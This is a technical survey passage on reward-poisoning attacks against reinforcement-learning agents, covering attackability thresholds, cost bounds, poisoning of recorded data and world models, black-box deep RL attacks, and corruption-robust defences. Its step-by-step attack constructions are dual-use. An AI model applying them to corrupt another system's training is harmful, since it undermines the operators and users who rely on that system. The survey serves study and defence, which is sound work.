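| Attack | Limit Δ | Steps off target, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Hand-built, learner-adaptive | 1 | 30.4 |
| Best found, learner-adaptive | 1 | 13 |

For the best attack, they used TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, to learn corrections to the hand-built one.

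The fixed attack had a smaller limit, so the table alone doesn't prove that adaptation made the difference, but other runs support that explanation. Raising Δ from 0.1 to 1 only slightly improved the best fixed attack the researchers could find. At 0.1, however, the adaptive attacks were no better than the fixed ones. Adapting to the victim therefore helps a lot, but only if the attacker can make large changes to the rewards.

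All the attacks still worked at 0.1, which is below Δ₃, so Δ₃ can't be treated as a safety limit. Only Δ₁ and Δ₂ rule attacks out, and on this chain they are so small that few real reward channels could enforce them. Both remain valid here despite the fixed learning rate, because the chain's moves and rewards aren't random and the two imaginary learners still converge.

### Why adapting to the victim is faster

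A fixed attack makes the wall attractive, but the robot still has to find it. Under π†, the robot also goes right in cells 2 to 4, so once it has learned this, it rarely goes near the wall. It moves left only when a random action happens to be "left", which is 5% of the time. Getting from cell 4 to cell 3 takes 20 steps on average. Getting from cell 3 to cell 2 takes another 400, because the robot usually heads straight back to the charger, and reaching cell 1 takes another 7,620. The total of 8,040 steps accounts for most of the 9,430 in the experiment. With one more cell, the total would be about 153,000 steps.

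Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their fixed attack, the time the victim spends off the target policy grows no faster than L⁵, where L is the number of steps the victim needs to try every action in every state. L can grow exponentially with the number of states, as it does in the chain.

The fast adaptive attack leads the victim to the states that matter. At each step, the attacker calculates what the victim's table entry would become with the true reward, then changes the reward just enough to put that entry above or below the entries for the other actions. Suppose the robot first moves right from cell 4. The true reward of 0.9 would raise the entry from 0 to 0.81. To bring it to −0.01, just below the 0 for "left", the attacker must lower the reward by 0.82 divided by the learning rate of 0.9, or about 0.91. After this one change, the robot prefers to go left in cell 4.

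A change of 0.91 is possible when Δ is 1 but not when it is 0.1, which helps explain why the advantage disappears at small limits. The victim's high learning rate also favours the attacker. Shifting a settled entry by 0.2 in one step takes a reward change of about 0.22 when the learning rate is 0.9, but 20 when it is 0.01. The figures of 30.4 and 13 steps are therefore weak evidence about victims that learn slowly.

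The attacker also has to steer the robot to each target state, so it deals with these states one at a time, starting with the one farthest from where episodes begin. In the chain, it first teaches the robot to go left everywhere, until the robot reaches cell 1 and learns to prefer the wall. It then teaches "right" in cell 2, followed by cells 3 and 4, without undoing what it taught in the earlier cells. In the opposite order, the robot would learn to turn back before reaching cell 1, and the attacker would again have to wait for random moves.

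If Δ is large enough for every change the attack calls for, the expected number of steps off target is at most

k|S||A|H/(1 − p) + (|A|/(1 − p)) × (|A|/p)ᵏ × D

where k is the number of target states, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum episode length and p is the probability of a random action. D is the longest expected journey between any two states when the victim takes the quickest route. In grid worlds whose episode length grows in proportion to |S|, this is polynomial in |S| for a fixed k.

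However, the bound grows exponentially with k, so it remains polynomial only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of |S|. It gives no useful guarantee to an attacker who wants to dictate behaviour in every state. In the chain, with four target cells and p = 0.1, the factor (|A|/p)ᵏ alone is 160,000 and the whole bound exceeds a million steps, while the attack took about 30. In tests on chains of 3 to 12 states with Δ = 2, the time off target grew roughly exponentially for the best fixed attack found and linearly for the adaptive ones.

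A tester who ran only the automatic search for attacks would have underestimated the danger in these experiments. When TD3 searched for an adaptive attack from scratch, it never achieved all the target actions on longer chains or on a 10 × 10 grid. It changed the victim's behaviour only in states the victim often visited. TD3 did much better when it started from the hand-built attack, and on one grid task it cut the time needed from about 1,000 steps to 500.

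### What the attacker has to know

These are white-box attacks. For the fixed attack, the attacker must know the environment's rewards and transition probabilities and the victim's discount factor, and must see each state and action. The adaptive attack also requires the victim's learning rate and its current Q-table at every step.

Keeping the table secret wouldn't help much. Q-learning updates contain no randomness of their own, so an attacker who knows the starting table and the learning rate can reconstruct the table by repeating each update.

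This is harder with a deep Q-network, because the attacker would have to track the network's weights, the replay memory and the random samples drawn from it. Zhang and colleagues tried such an attack on a trained network that balances a pole on a moving cart. To keep the problem manageable, they let only the network's last layer continue learning. The attack was designed only to cause damage, and it ruined the victim's performance much faster than subtracting 1.1 from every reward did.

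### When the victim generalises

The thresholds apply to a victim that stores its values in a table. Many learners instead describe actions by shared features, so a false reward for one action changes their estimates for others. This can make an attack impossible without large total changes to the rewards.

*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives an example in which a learner repeatedly chooses among three options with feature pairs (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2). An option's expected reward is a weighted sum of its two features. Both true weights are 1, so the expected rewards are 1, 3 and 1. The attacker wants the learner to choose the first option almost every time.

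If the attack succeeds, the learner chooses the first option in nearly every round, so changing that option's reward would mean altering rewards nearly every time. To keep the total change to the rewards small, the attacker has to leave the first option's reward at 1, which fixes the second weight at 1. If the attacker makes the first weight look like w, the other two options appear to pay 2 + w and 2 − w. At least one of these is always 2 or more, so the first option can't look best. Without the third option, the attack is easy because setting w = −2 makes the second option appear to pay 0, which is less than the first option's 1.

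Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend this test from single choices to linear Markov decision processes, in which actions lead to new states. Each action a in state s has a list of d features, φ(s, a). The expected reward at step h of an episode is φ(s, a) · θ_h, where θ_h is a list of weights. The transition probabilities are also linear in the features. An ordinary table is a special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature.

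The test looks for false weights θ†_h that make π† the best policy by the largest possible margin m:

maximise m, subject to

- Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ m + Q†(s, a) for every other action a
- φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ_h
- ‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d

Q† denotes the Q-values under the false weights. The first two constraints apply at every step, in every state π† can reach at that step. This optimisation problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably if the features, weights and transition probabilities are known.

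The first constraint requires the target action to beat every alternative by at least m. A tie wouldn't be enough, because a no-regret learner doesn't favor either of two equally good actions. The second leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged, so the attacker alters nothing while the victim takes those actions. The third limits the size of the false weights, since an attacker who could impose arbitrarily large penalties would have an unrealistic advantage.

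If the largest m is positive, the attacker can use the false weights to generate rewards whenever the victim departs from π†, and leave the rewards alone otherwise. Each departure then adds at least m to the victim's regret, measured by the rewards it sees. If m is 0.1, a victim with a regret of 500 after 100,000 episodes can have departed from π† in at most 5,000 of them. For any no-regret learner, the number of departures and the attacker's total cost therefore grow more slowly than the number of episodes.

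If the largest m is zero or negative, the authors call the environment intrinsically robust. Suppose an attack that altered only a small share of the rewards succeeded against a learner of this kind. The learner would have received mostly genuine rewards for the target actions, so its estimates for them would be nearly correct, and it would have to rank them at least as high as all other actions. One could then use those estimates to construct false weights that satisfy the constraints with m of at least zero, which contradicts a negative maximum. A maximum of exactly zero also rules out success, because their definition requires the target actions to be strictly better. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, had already constructed a two-state case that can't be attacked through bounded rewards alone, and its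 margin is −0.1.

"Intrinsically robust" is a weaker description than it sounds. An environment counts as attackable only if every no-regret learner can be attacked with small total changes to the rewards, so it counts as robust if even one such learner cannot. In the example with three options, a learner that ignored the features and estimated each option separately would still be vulnerable, since Wang and colleagues show that this kind of learner always is. For linear Markov decision processes, the learner in the proof is a version of LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that fits the weights by regression and favours actions with uncertain estimates. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe it as the ordinary, undefended algorithm, but their proof strengthens its regularisation (a pull towards small weights) over time. The altered version is still a no-regret learner, though its regret bound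 grows as T^(3/4) rather than √T.

The earlier thresholds also allow attacks that the program rules out. In the one-state example, the fixed attack with changes of just over 0.25 has to raise B's reward every time the victim chooses B, so the changes add up to about 25,000 over 100,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success because they measure only the time the victim spends off target. The program forbids any change to B's reward, so the attacker must lower A's by more than 0.5.

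Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues state that the largest margin is 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ) if a per-step limit Δ replaces the limit on the weights. This formula would put the boundary at 0.475 in this example, which contradicts their own second constraint. Solving the program is safer than using the formula.

### Trials on learned representations

Few real tasks come with features that make rewards and transitions linear. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore used a neural network method called CTRL to learn such features for three simulated control tasks and a small grid game. The attacker tried to make a two-legged running robot (Half-Cheetah) run backwards, a car in a valley (MountainCar) climb the wrong hill, a pendulum stay at 90 degrees instead of upright, and the agent in the grid game (FrozenLake) miss the goal.

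CTRL produces a different representation each time it runs, and the program classed some as attackable and others as robust. The researchers collected 100 of each and attacked learners without defences for up to 20,000 episodes. They judged the attacks' success by the learners' behaviour, such as a negative average speed for the robot.

| Task | Attack predicted to succeed: victim reached the target | Attack predicted to fail: victim did not reach it |
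|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 98% | 93% |

As a second measure, the researchers tested whether the attacker's total changes levelled off. They fitted a straight line to the first 500 steps and checked whether the later totals stayed below it. The totals stayed below the line in all the cases classed as attackable. In the cases classed as robust, this measure matched the prediction 92–100% of the time.

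These results support using the test to rank representations, and its predictions that an attack would succeed were more reliable than its predictions that one would fail. In 7–12% of the cases predicted to be robust, the victim adopted the target behaviour anyway. This doesn't disprove the theorem, which concerns low-cost attacks over very long runs, but it does mean that a "robust" label is not a guarantee. The trials also used only the researchers' own white-box attack, so a different attack might have succeeded more often.

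The larger problem is that the two classes came from the same tasks. If the program classes the Half-Cheetah representation from one CTRL run as robust and that from another as attackable, the result can't be a property of Half-Cheetah itself. The representations become more alike as CTRL converges, but the researchers stopped training early and tuned settings by hand to get enough of each class. Some "robust" results may therefore be due to incomplete training.

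A separate test on artificial environments measured how sensitive the verdict is to errors in its inputs. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the reward weights left the verdict unchanged in at least 98% of clear cases, but in only 60% of cases with a margin between −0.1 and 0.1. Errors in the transition probabilities never changed it. Even small errors in the features often did, which matters for CTRL because it has to learn the features.

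In their theoretical section, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no guarantee for the original environment. Their conclusion that the method "accurately predicts attack success in the original environments" is stronger than the trials support. A negative margin protects a victim only if the victim learns with those features, the features describe the task accurately, and the victim's algorithm resists attack as the one in the proof does. A positive margin is more useful in practice because it comes with a specific attack, which an assessor can run against the real agent in its original environment.

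## Estimating the cost of reward poisoning against different learners

Even when an attacker can force a target policy, doing so may require changing the rewards too much. The total change depends largely on which rewards the attacker alters. Against a victim that is still collecting experience, the attacker can usually keep the total smaller by leaving the rewards for target actions alone and lowering the others. The victim learns to avoid the lowered actions, so the attacker has less and less to change.

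### Why the cost can grow more slowly than the run

In the earlier one-state example, action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives 0.5, and the attacker wants the victim to choose B. Suppose the victim makes a million choices and the attacker lowers the reward to 0.4 whenever it chooses A. B now looks better by 0.1, so each choice of A adds 0.1 to the victim's regret, measured with the altered rewards. If that regret is at most √T after T steps, which is 1,000 for a million steps, the victim chooses A at most 10,000 times. The attacker therefore alters at most 1% of the rewards, by 0.6 each, for a total change of at most 6,000.

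Raising B's reward to 1.1 would create the same gap with the same change of 0.6. But the attacker would have to make that change every time the victim chose B, at a total cost of about 600,000. Over 100 million steps, the bound on the cost of penalising A rises to 60,000, while the cost of rewarding B rises to about 60 million.

A larger penalty can lower the total attack cost. If the attacker cuts A's reward to 0 and the same regret bound holds, the victim can choose A at most 2,000 times and each change adds 1, so the total is at most 2,000. A strict limit on the size of each change can therefore raise the total.

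Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, prove a similar result for environments with many states. If the altered rewards make π† better than every other policy by at least m in average reward per step, the expected number of departures from π† is at most

(μ_max / m) × (expected regret + 2 max |V|)

V measures how much better or worse than average each starting state is under π†. μ_max is the largest share of its time that a victim can spend in any one state if it follows π† everywhere except in that state. With a single state, μ_max is 1 and V is 0, which gives the 10,000 departures above.

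The attacker can confirm the margin m by comparing π† only with policies that differ from it in one state. With 10 states and 4 actions, that means 30 comparisons instead of more than a million. The smallest sufficient penalty for a non-target action a in state s is

max(0, Q(s, a) − V(s) + m/μ)

where Q and V assume that the victim follows π† afterwards, and μ is the share of time it would spend in s if it took action a there.

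In the corridor, suppose the attacker wants the robot to go left in cell 1, into the wall, and right everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, hitting the wall forever is worth −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, while going right is worth 0.458. The penalty for going right from cell 1 must therefore exceed 1.458. Raising the reward for each bump by just over 0.146 would also work, but the attacker would have to pay for every bump. The penalty is ten times as large, yet it costs less overall once the robot goes right on fewer than one in eleven visits to cell 1. (The theorem assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state, which isn't true of the corridor, but the calculation for cell 1 doesn't depend on this.)

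An attack's cost can be large even if it grows slowly. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the regret of UCBVI, a leading algorithm for small environments, as growing like √(H²SAT), where H is the episode length, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and T is the number of steps. For 100 states, 4 actions and episodes of 20 steps, that is 400√T, ignoring constant factors. If each departure from the attacker's target policy adds 0.1 to the regret, the bound allows four million departures after a million steps, which is no restriction. The bound falls to 1% of steps only after 160 billion steps. Learners often do much better than their guarantees, but an assessor has to measure that.

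The argument also fails if the victim never stops exploring. A victim that chooses between A and B at random on 10% of steps keeps choosing A at least 5% of the time, which adds about 30,000 to the attacker's cost per million steps. In simulations with four and nine states, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues found that the average cost per step kept falling against UCRL, a no-regret learner, but levelled off against Q-learning with a constant exploration rate. When the attack also changed the feedback for target actions, the total cost grew in proportion to the length of the run. These simulations altered transitions as well as rewards, so they support the mechanism but don't show the cost of changing rewards alone.

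If the victim generalises between actions, a suitable penalty may not exist, which is what the test by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checks.

### Recorded rewards

With recorded data, the attacker loses this advantage because the victim has already taken the non-target actions in the log.

Ma and colleagues formulate the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker has the log, knows how the victim estimates the environment from it, and looks for altered rewards r that

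minimise ‖r − r⁰‖, subject to

- R̂(s, a) = the average altered reward recorded for action a in state s
- Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ × the expected value of Q(s′, π†(s′))
- Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + m for every other action a

Here r⁰ is the list of original rewards and m is again a margin, now between Q-values. The problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution. Ma and colleagues prove that a solution always exists if the log covers every action in every state and there is no limit on individual changes. The attacker can choose a Q-table with m for every target action and 0 for every other action, then compute the rewards that produce it.

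Their smallest example has two states and four records. Staying in a state gives a reward of 1, moving to the other gives 0, and the attacker wants the victim always to move. With γ = 0.9 and m = 1, the solution swaps these rewards, which makes moving worth 10 and staying worth 9. The four changes add up to 4, the same total as lowering only the rewards for staying from 1 to −1. Leaving the rewards for the target actions unchanged doesn't reduce the total here, because the change to each record counts once, however often the victim later acts on it.

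Ma and colleagues also prove bounds on the cost. For the sum of the sizes of the changes, C, they are

½(1 − γ) G n_min ≤ C ≤ ½(1 + γ) G N

where N is the number of records, n_min is the smallest number for any action in any state, and G is the most by which a target action's original Q-value falls short of what it needs, including the margin. In the example, G is 2, so the bounds are 0.1 and 7.6. They are too far apart to give a precise estimate, but they do show how the cost grows. If the log becomes ten times as long with the same mix of actions, both bounds increase tenfold.

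The changes can still be small compared with the rewards. Ma and colleagues simulated a vehicle whose controller learned from 400 recorded steps. Their attack made the vehicle stop near a different point. The changes had a Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) of 0.73, against 112.94 for the original rewards, so the average change per step was at most 0.037. But this target was easy, since the new policy responded to position and speed almost exactly as the old one did and differed mainly in where the vehicle stopped. In two grid worlds, where the attack had to reroute the agent, the norm of the changes was about 12% and 3% of the norm of the original rewards.

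The attacker can minimise the sum of the absolute changes instead of their Euclidean norm. This concentrates the attack on a small fraction of the records, which suits an attacker who can edit only a few records but can change them a lot.

*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) presents an attack on deep learners that does not require knowing which algorithm the victim will use. The "policy contrast" attack searches for good and bad policies that the log covers, then alters the rewards to make the bad ones look good and the good ones look bad. The attacker must stay within limits on the change to each record and on the total change. In experiments, the attack worked against several leading offline algorithms and on different datasets. Unlike the optimisation by Ma and colleagues, it aims to damage performance and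 does not guarantee that the reward changes are the smallest possible.

### Recorded transitions and learned world models

An attacker who can edit a log may prefer to change the recorded next states and leave the rewards alone. This matters for agents that plan with a world model, a neural network trained to predict the next state. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attack the periodic updates of such a model in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*. Their main victim, TD-MPC2, started with a model trained on a million clean transitions and updated it on 5,000 new ones. The attacker could replace the next state in up to 10% of the new transitions, but left the current states, actions and rewards unchanged.

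The attacker first searches for a harmful world model that predicts the environment fairly accurately but leads the planner to act badly. It then selects the 10% of transitions that fit this model worst and changes their next states so that training on the altered data pushes the victim's model towards the harmful one. A penalty keeps the size of each alteration close to the clean model's ordinary prediction error.

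Across 12 simulated control tasks, average returns fell by between 4% and 25%. The largest percentage drop, from 637 to 478, was in a task with a running dog. On two tasks, alterations in random directions did more damage than the computed attack. These results come from a setting that favoured stealth, and relaxing it increased the damage. On some tasks, installing the harmful model directly did much more damage (the dog's return fell to 270), so attacking through the data can be much less harmful.

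The alterations were hard to detect. On a pushing task, a detector that accumulated prediction errors along each trajectory scored 0.509, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.864 when the attacker put less weight on stealth. However, Hu and colleagues didn't test detectors designed for this attack, and their main attacker knew the victim's model and its weights.

As with recorded rewards, the attack's effect depends on the amount of clean data. When the set of new data grew but the number of altered transitions stayed fixed, the attack weakened but still had some effect.

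### Online learners in an unknown environment

The smallest sufficient penalty depends on Q-values, which an attacker can't calculate without knowing the environment. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues show how an attacker can gather the missing information by sacrificing some victims. Their attack, U2, targets learners that enter the same environment one after another, such as personal assistants deployed to different users. The attacker sees each state, action and genuine reward, but doesn't know the environment or the learning algorithm.

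The attacker first replaces every reward with a coin flip, 0 or 1, whatever the victim does. The victim then has no reason to settle on any action. If it rarely tried one, it couldn't tell whether that action was slightly better than the rest, and it would fail in environments where that action was better. A learner with a strong enough performance guarantee must therefore keep trying every action, while the attacker collects the true rewards and transitions.

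The attacker works out a range of environments that fit these observations. It then uses the highest plausible value of each non-target action and the lowest plausible value of following π† to set penalties large enough for every environment in that range. It applies these penalties to later learners and makes no other changes.

The paper proves that each departure then costs at most a chosen amount more than it would cost an attacker who knew the environment. This cost includes a fixed charge for each departure as well as the change to the reward. The number of learners needed for exploration grows only with the logarithm of the total number of learners, so exploration's share of the average cost approaches zero as the total grows.

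That may take a very large population of learners. In an example with 10 states, 4 actions, a million learners and γ = 0.9, suppose the true rewards span a range of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1. To guarantee an extra cost of at most 0.1 per departure, with a 5% failure parameter, the stopping rule requires at least 2.8 billion observations of every action in every state. If each learner takes a million steps, collecting these observations uses up more than 110,000 of the million learners. The paper reports no experiments that show whether a less cautious rule would work. An attacker who has already watched many ordinary learners can skip the exploration phase, so past access to logs can lower the cost of a later attack.

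### Deep learners

No comparable guarantee exists for neural networks, and the evidence comes mostly from simulations. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) describes an attack on policy-gradient learners, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions after each batch of experience. The attacker can intercept and alter a limited number of batches before the victim learns from them, and can change each one only by a limited amount.

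For rewards, the limit on each batch applies to the root mean square of the changes. In a batch of 100 rewards with a limit of 0.5, the attacker can change every reward by 0.5 or a single reward by 5.

The attack, called VA2C-P, calculates the most damaging change to each batch and simulates the victim's next update with and without it. If the two resulting policies differ enough, the attacker uses the altered batch. The threshold depends on the remaining budget, so with 20 alterations left and 100 updates to go, the difference has to rank among the largest 20% so far. To judge the damage, the attacker trains its own value network on the genuine rewards, which a poisoned victim no longer sees. The attack considers only the next update, so it can miss changes that would do their damage later.

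Sun and colleagues tested four learning algorithms on five simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to making a two-legged robot run. VA2C-P reduced returns more than random changes did, and random changes sometimes helped the victim. Choosing vulnerable updates also worked better than attacking at random times in almost all cases. The attack still worked, but did less damage, when the attacker knew the victim's learning algorithm but couldn't see its network and had to train an imitation of it.

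*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a much simpler method that doesn't require this knowledge. At each step, the attacker subtracts

Δ × d(a, π†(s))

from the reward, where d is the distance between the victim's action and the target action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If actions are discrete, d is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. The attacker needs only the target policy and the victim's current state and action.

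The total change is at most Δ times the average distance times the number of steps. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves that this total is small if the victim takes nearly optimal actions for most of its training in the altered environment. For deep learners, that condition is an assumption, which the experiments below test. The "expert" targets are policies that perform the original task well, while the "random" target is an arbitrary policy.

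| Task and target | Δ | Average distance from target, no attack | Average distance, attack | Average change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, random | 5 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Acrobot, expert | 5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| CartPole, expert | 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper, expert | 20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d, expert | 30 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

The attack brought the victim closer to the target in every case, but not always with small changes to the reward. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up, so an average change of 1.20 exceeds the genuine reward. The expert policy in Walker2d receives 4,622 per episode, or about 4.6 per step if the episode lasts the full 1,000 steps, and the attacker changes rewards by about twice that. The Acrobot results are much stronger evidence that the attack can work with small changes.

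Part of this cost comes from the attacker not knowing the environment. In the corridor, an attacker who knows the Q-values penalises only moves right from cell 1. A black-box attacker who uses the same penalty everywhere also incurs the cost of penalising exploratory moves left from other cells, where moving right is already the better choice.

An attacker still uses much less of its budget if it leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged. In one MountainCar test, the total budget was 0.3 per step over 240,000 steps, and each reward could be changed by up to 3. An attack that changed every reward by 3 would exhaust this budget after 24,000 steps, a tenth of the training. The attack that penalised only departures from the target actions kept the victim's behaviour close to the target for much longer.

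The same paper compares this attack with VA2C-P on a simulated swimmer, using target policies that always take the same action. The two were about equally effective, even though VA2C-P had access to the victim's network, and the simpler attack ran about 50 times faster. This suggests that hiding the network offers little protection if an attacker can see the actions and alter the rewards, although one task with such simple targets can't show that access to the network gives no advantage.

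The experiments also show that the total cost can rise or fall as Δ increases. A larger penalty may teach the victim to depart less often, but once the victim departs only through routine exploration, a larger penalty just raises the cost of each departure. Estimating the cost for a particular agent therefore requires testing several penalties on a copy of the learner, with its real exploration settings and training length.

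## Limiting the damage from corrupted rewards

Some learners need no added defense when the actions differ greatly in value. Otherwise, the learning algorithm has to account for false rewards, and how well it can do so depends on what the defender knows. A defender who knows the attacker's aim can partly reconstruct the true rewards. A defender who knows only that the attacker's budget is limited needs a learner that can tolerate a small number of false rewards. If the budget is unlimited, the learner has to receive some genuine rewards through a channel the attacker can't alter.

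### Working backwards from the attacker's aim

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a defender who sees only the poisoned rewards R̂. The attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards, measured by the Euclidean norm, that lets its target policy π† outscore every other policy by at least m. A policy's score is its expected discounted return times 1 − γ, which puts it on the scale of a single reward. The defender knows the transition probabilities, so they can find π† by computing the best policy for R̂.

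The defender considers every reward function R that this attack could have turned into R̂, and chooses the policy with the best worst case:

max_π min_R score(π, R), subject to R̂ = Attack(R, π†, m)

The constraint is informative because an attacker trying to minimize its changes stops as soon as it reaches the margin m. The attacker may therefore have lowered the reward of an action that falls short of the target by exactly m, but it had no reason to change the reward of an action that falls short by more.

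One of their examples has a single state and seven actions. Action X gives a reward of 10, Y gives 9 and Z, the attacker's target, gives 3. The other four give too little to matter. With m = 1, the smallest successful attack lowers X and Y to 7 and raises Z to 8. The defender sees only these altered rewards. If the attacker lowered X by x and Y by y, the true rewards are 7 + x, 7 + y and 8 − x − y, because the smallest attack leaves the total unchanged. A policy that chooses Z more often than X or Y could do arbitrarily badly, since x and y could be very large. The best policy that avoids this risk chooses each of the three a third of the time and gets an average reward of 22/3, or about 7.3, whatever x and y are. An undefended agent would always choose Z and get 3.

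With many states, the same reasoning leads to a linear program, which standard software can solve for small tabular problems. The resulting policy's true score is never lower than its score under the poisoned rewards, so the defender can calculate a guaranteed minimum without knowing the true rewards. On a four-state chain, the best policy scores 0.34, the target policy −0.42 and the defence 0.03, which equals the guaranteed minimum.

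Despite this guarantee, the defence doesn't always beat the target policy π†. In an earlier version of the paper, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) show that the defence limits the loss to roughly half if actions don't affect which state comes next. In some other environments, the defence can do arbitrarily worse than π†, depending on the true rewards.

### Guessing the margin wrongly

The defender rarely knows m, so it must guess an upper limit, m_D. Guessing too high does no harm after a real attack, because the defender can work out the true margin from the gap between the best and second-best policies. But it can lower the defender's reward when there was no attack. For example, if the true rewards are 10 for X and 9 for Y, a defender with m_D = 2 treats the gap of 1 as suspicious, chooses between them at random and loses 0.5 per step on average. If the guess is too low, the defender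 finds nothing suspicious and adopts π†.

An attacker who knows about the defence can therefore choose a margin just above m_D. In the example, raising m from 1 to 2.1 disables the defence completely and increases the Euclidean norm of the changes by only about 14%, from 6.2 to 7.1. The defender could respond by removing the limit on m_D, but would then randomise even between actions with genuine rewards of 10 and 4, losing an average of 3 per step.

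The attacker may also change the rewards more than it needs to. Suppose it leaves X and Y alone and raises Z from 3 to 11. With m_D = 2, the defence then chooses between Z and X at random. Its average reward should be at least 10.5 but is actually 6.5. That is still better than the 3 from always choosing Z, but the guarantee no longer holds. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defender needs some knowledge of what the attacker is minimising. If the attacker could be minimising anything, no policy has a guaranteed minimum reward. If the attacker minimises only the largest single change, some poisoned rewards contain too little information for any guarantee.

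Accidental noise causes a similar problem. In simulations, random errors added after the attack hid some of the suspicious actions because their gaps no longer matched exactly. Accepting near matches made the defence more robust to noise but could lower its score without noise.

### Tolerating a limited amount of corruption

If the defender can't assume anything about the attacker's aim, it can use an online learner whose regret, measured with the true rewards, grows gradually with the total corruption, C. Standard learners for small environments lack this property. They are optimistic, meaning they choose the action whose value could plausibly be highest given the data so far. A few false rewards early can make the best action look poor, and the learner then rarely tries it again.

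*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) lets the attacker change both rewards and transitions, and defines C as the number of corrupted episodes. The algorithm runs several learners, called layers, in parallel. Each layer ℓ keeps its own sample of about one episode in 2^ℓ. If the attacker corrupts 64 episodes, layer 6 receives only one of them on average. The higher layers learn slowly, but corruption has little effect on them, so each one restricts the layer below to actions that could still be best.

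In environments with many states, a misled lower layer may visit states where the higher layers have no data, so they can't correct it there. The algorithm therefore occasionally switches to a higher layer in the middle of an episode, which then collects data from those states too.

*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) treats each complete policy as a single option. Instead of permanently discarding policies that look poor, its main algorithm keeps trying them occasionally, over longer and longer periods, so that genuine data eventually outweighs early corruption. If the attacker changes only rewards and commits to the changes before seeing the learner's choice, the added regret is proportional to the total corruption, C. Corrupted transitions add terms that grow with C². The method is impractical because its computing time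 grows with the number of policies, which is about 10³⁰ for a problem with 10 states, 4 actions and episodes of 5 steps.

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) removes the C² term with an efficient algorithm. The algorithm runs copies of a learner that requires C as an input, giving each copy a different guess at C, each double the last. Copies with higher guesses are more cautious and run less often. If a copy with a low guess earns clearly less reward than one with a higher guess, the low guess must be wrong, and the algorithm drops that copy.

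The table compares the bounds for a million episodes, each with a return between 0 and 1, so no learner can lose more than a million. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the environment, and counts each corrupted episode as 1.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | C = 100 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | (1 + C)√T + C² | 111,000 | 110 million |
| Chen and colleagues, corrupted transitions | √T + C² | 11,000 | 100 million |
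| Wei and colleagues | √T + C | 1,100 | 11,000 |

When C is 10,000, or 1% of the episodes, the first two bounds exceed the largest possible loss, so they guarantee nothing. They are useful only when C is below √T, which is 1,000 here. The third bound remains useful until C is close to the number of episodes.

These figures show how regret grows but omit factors that affect its size. In the full theorem of Lykouris and colleagues, the leading term also contains H³ ln² T, where H is the episode length and T is the total number of steps. For episodes of 20 steps and a million steps overall, that factor alone is about 1.5 million. The guarantees are also weaker when an algorithm generalises between states. For linear Markov decision processes, the efficient algorithm of Wei and colleagues has a bound of √((1 + C)T), which is about 100,000 when C is 10,000 and T is a million. They also achieve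 √T + C, but only with an algorithm that is too slow to use.

A clear gap between actions can reduce the effect further. The more recent *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a regret bound of about U + √(UC), where U shrinks as the gap grows. This result is for the full-information setting, in which the learner also sees the rewards of actions it didn't take, as few real agents can.

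### An attacker who sees the action first

The √T + C bound can make a learner seem safer than it is, because its C differs from the attack cost in the previous section. Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker alters the environment before the learner chooses. Their C therefore adds up the largest change to any action in each episode, even one the learner never takes.

The difference matters for the earlier attack, which makes a victim prefer action B, whose reward is 0.5, by lowering A's reward from 1 to 0.4. The attacker changes the victim's rewards by at most 6,000 in total over a million steps. But A's reward is effectively 0.4 throughout, a change of 0.6 at every step, so the C in the theorem is 600,000. The victim can't lose more than 500,000 in this environment, so the bound puts no useful limit on the damage from this attack.

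A better algorithm cannot solve this problem either, unless it has higher regret in some genuine environment. The learner cannot distinguish the attacked environment from a genuine one in which A yields 0.4. A learner that keeps its regret below √T in every genuine environment must settle on B in that one, so it also settles on B under attack. An attacker who sees each action and can change the rewards by a total of 6√T therefore defeats every such learner.

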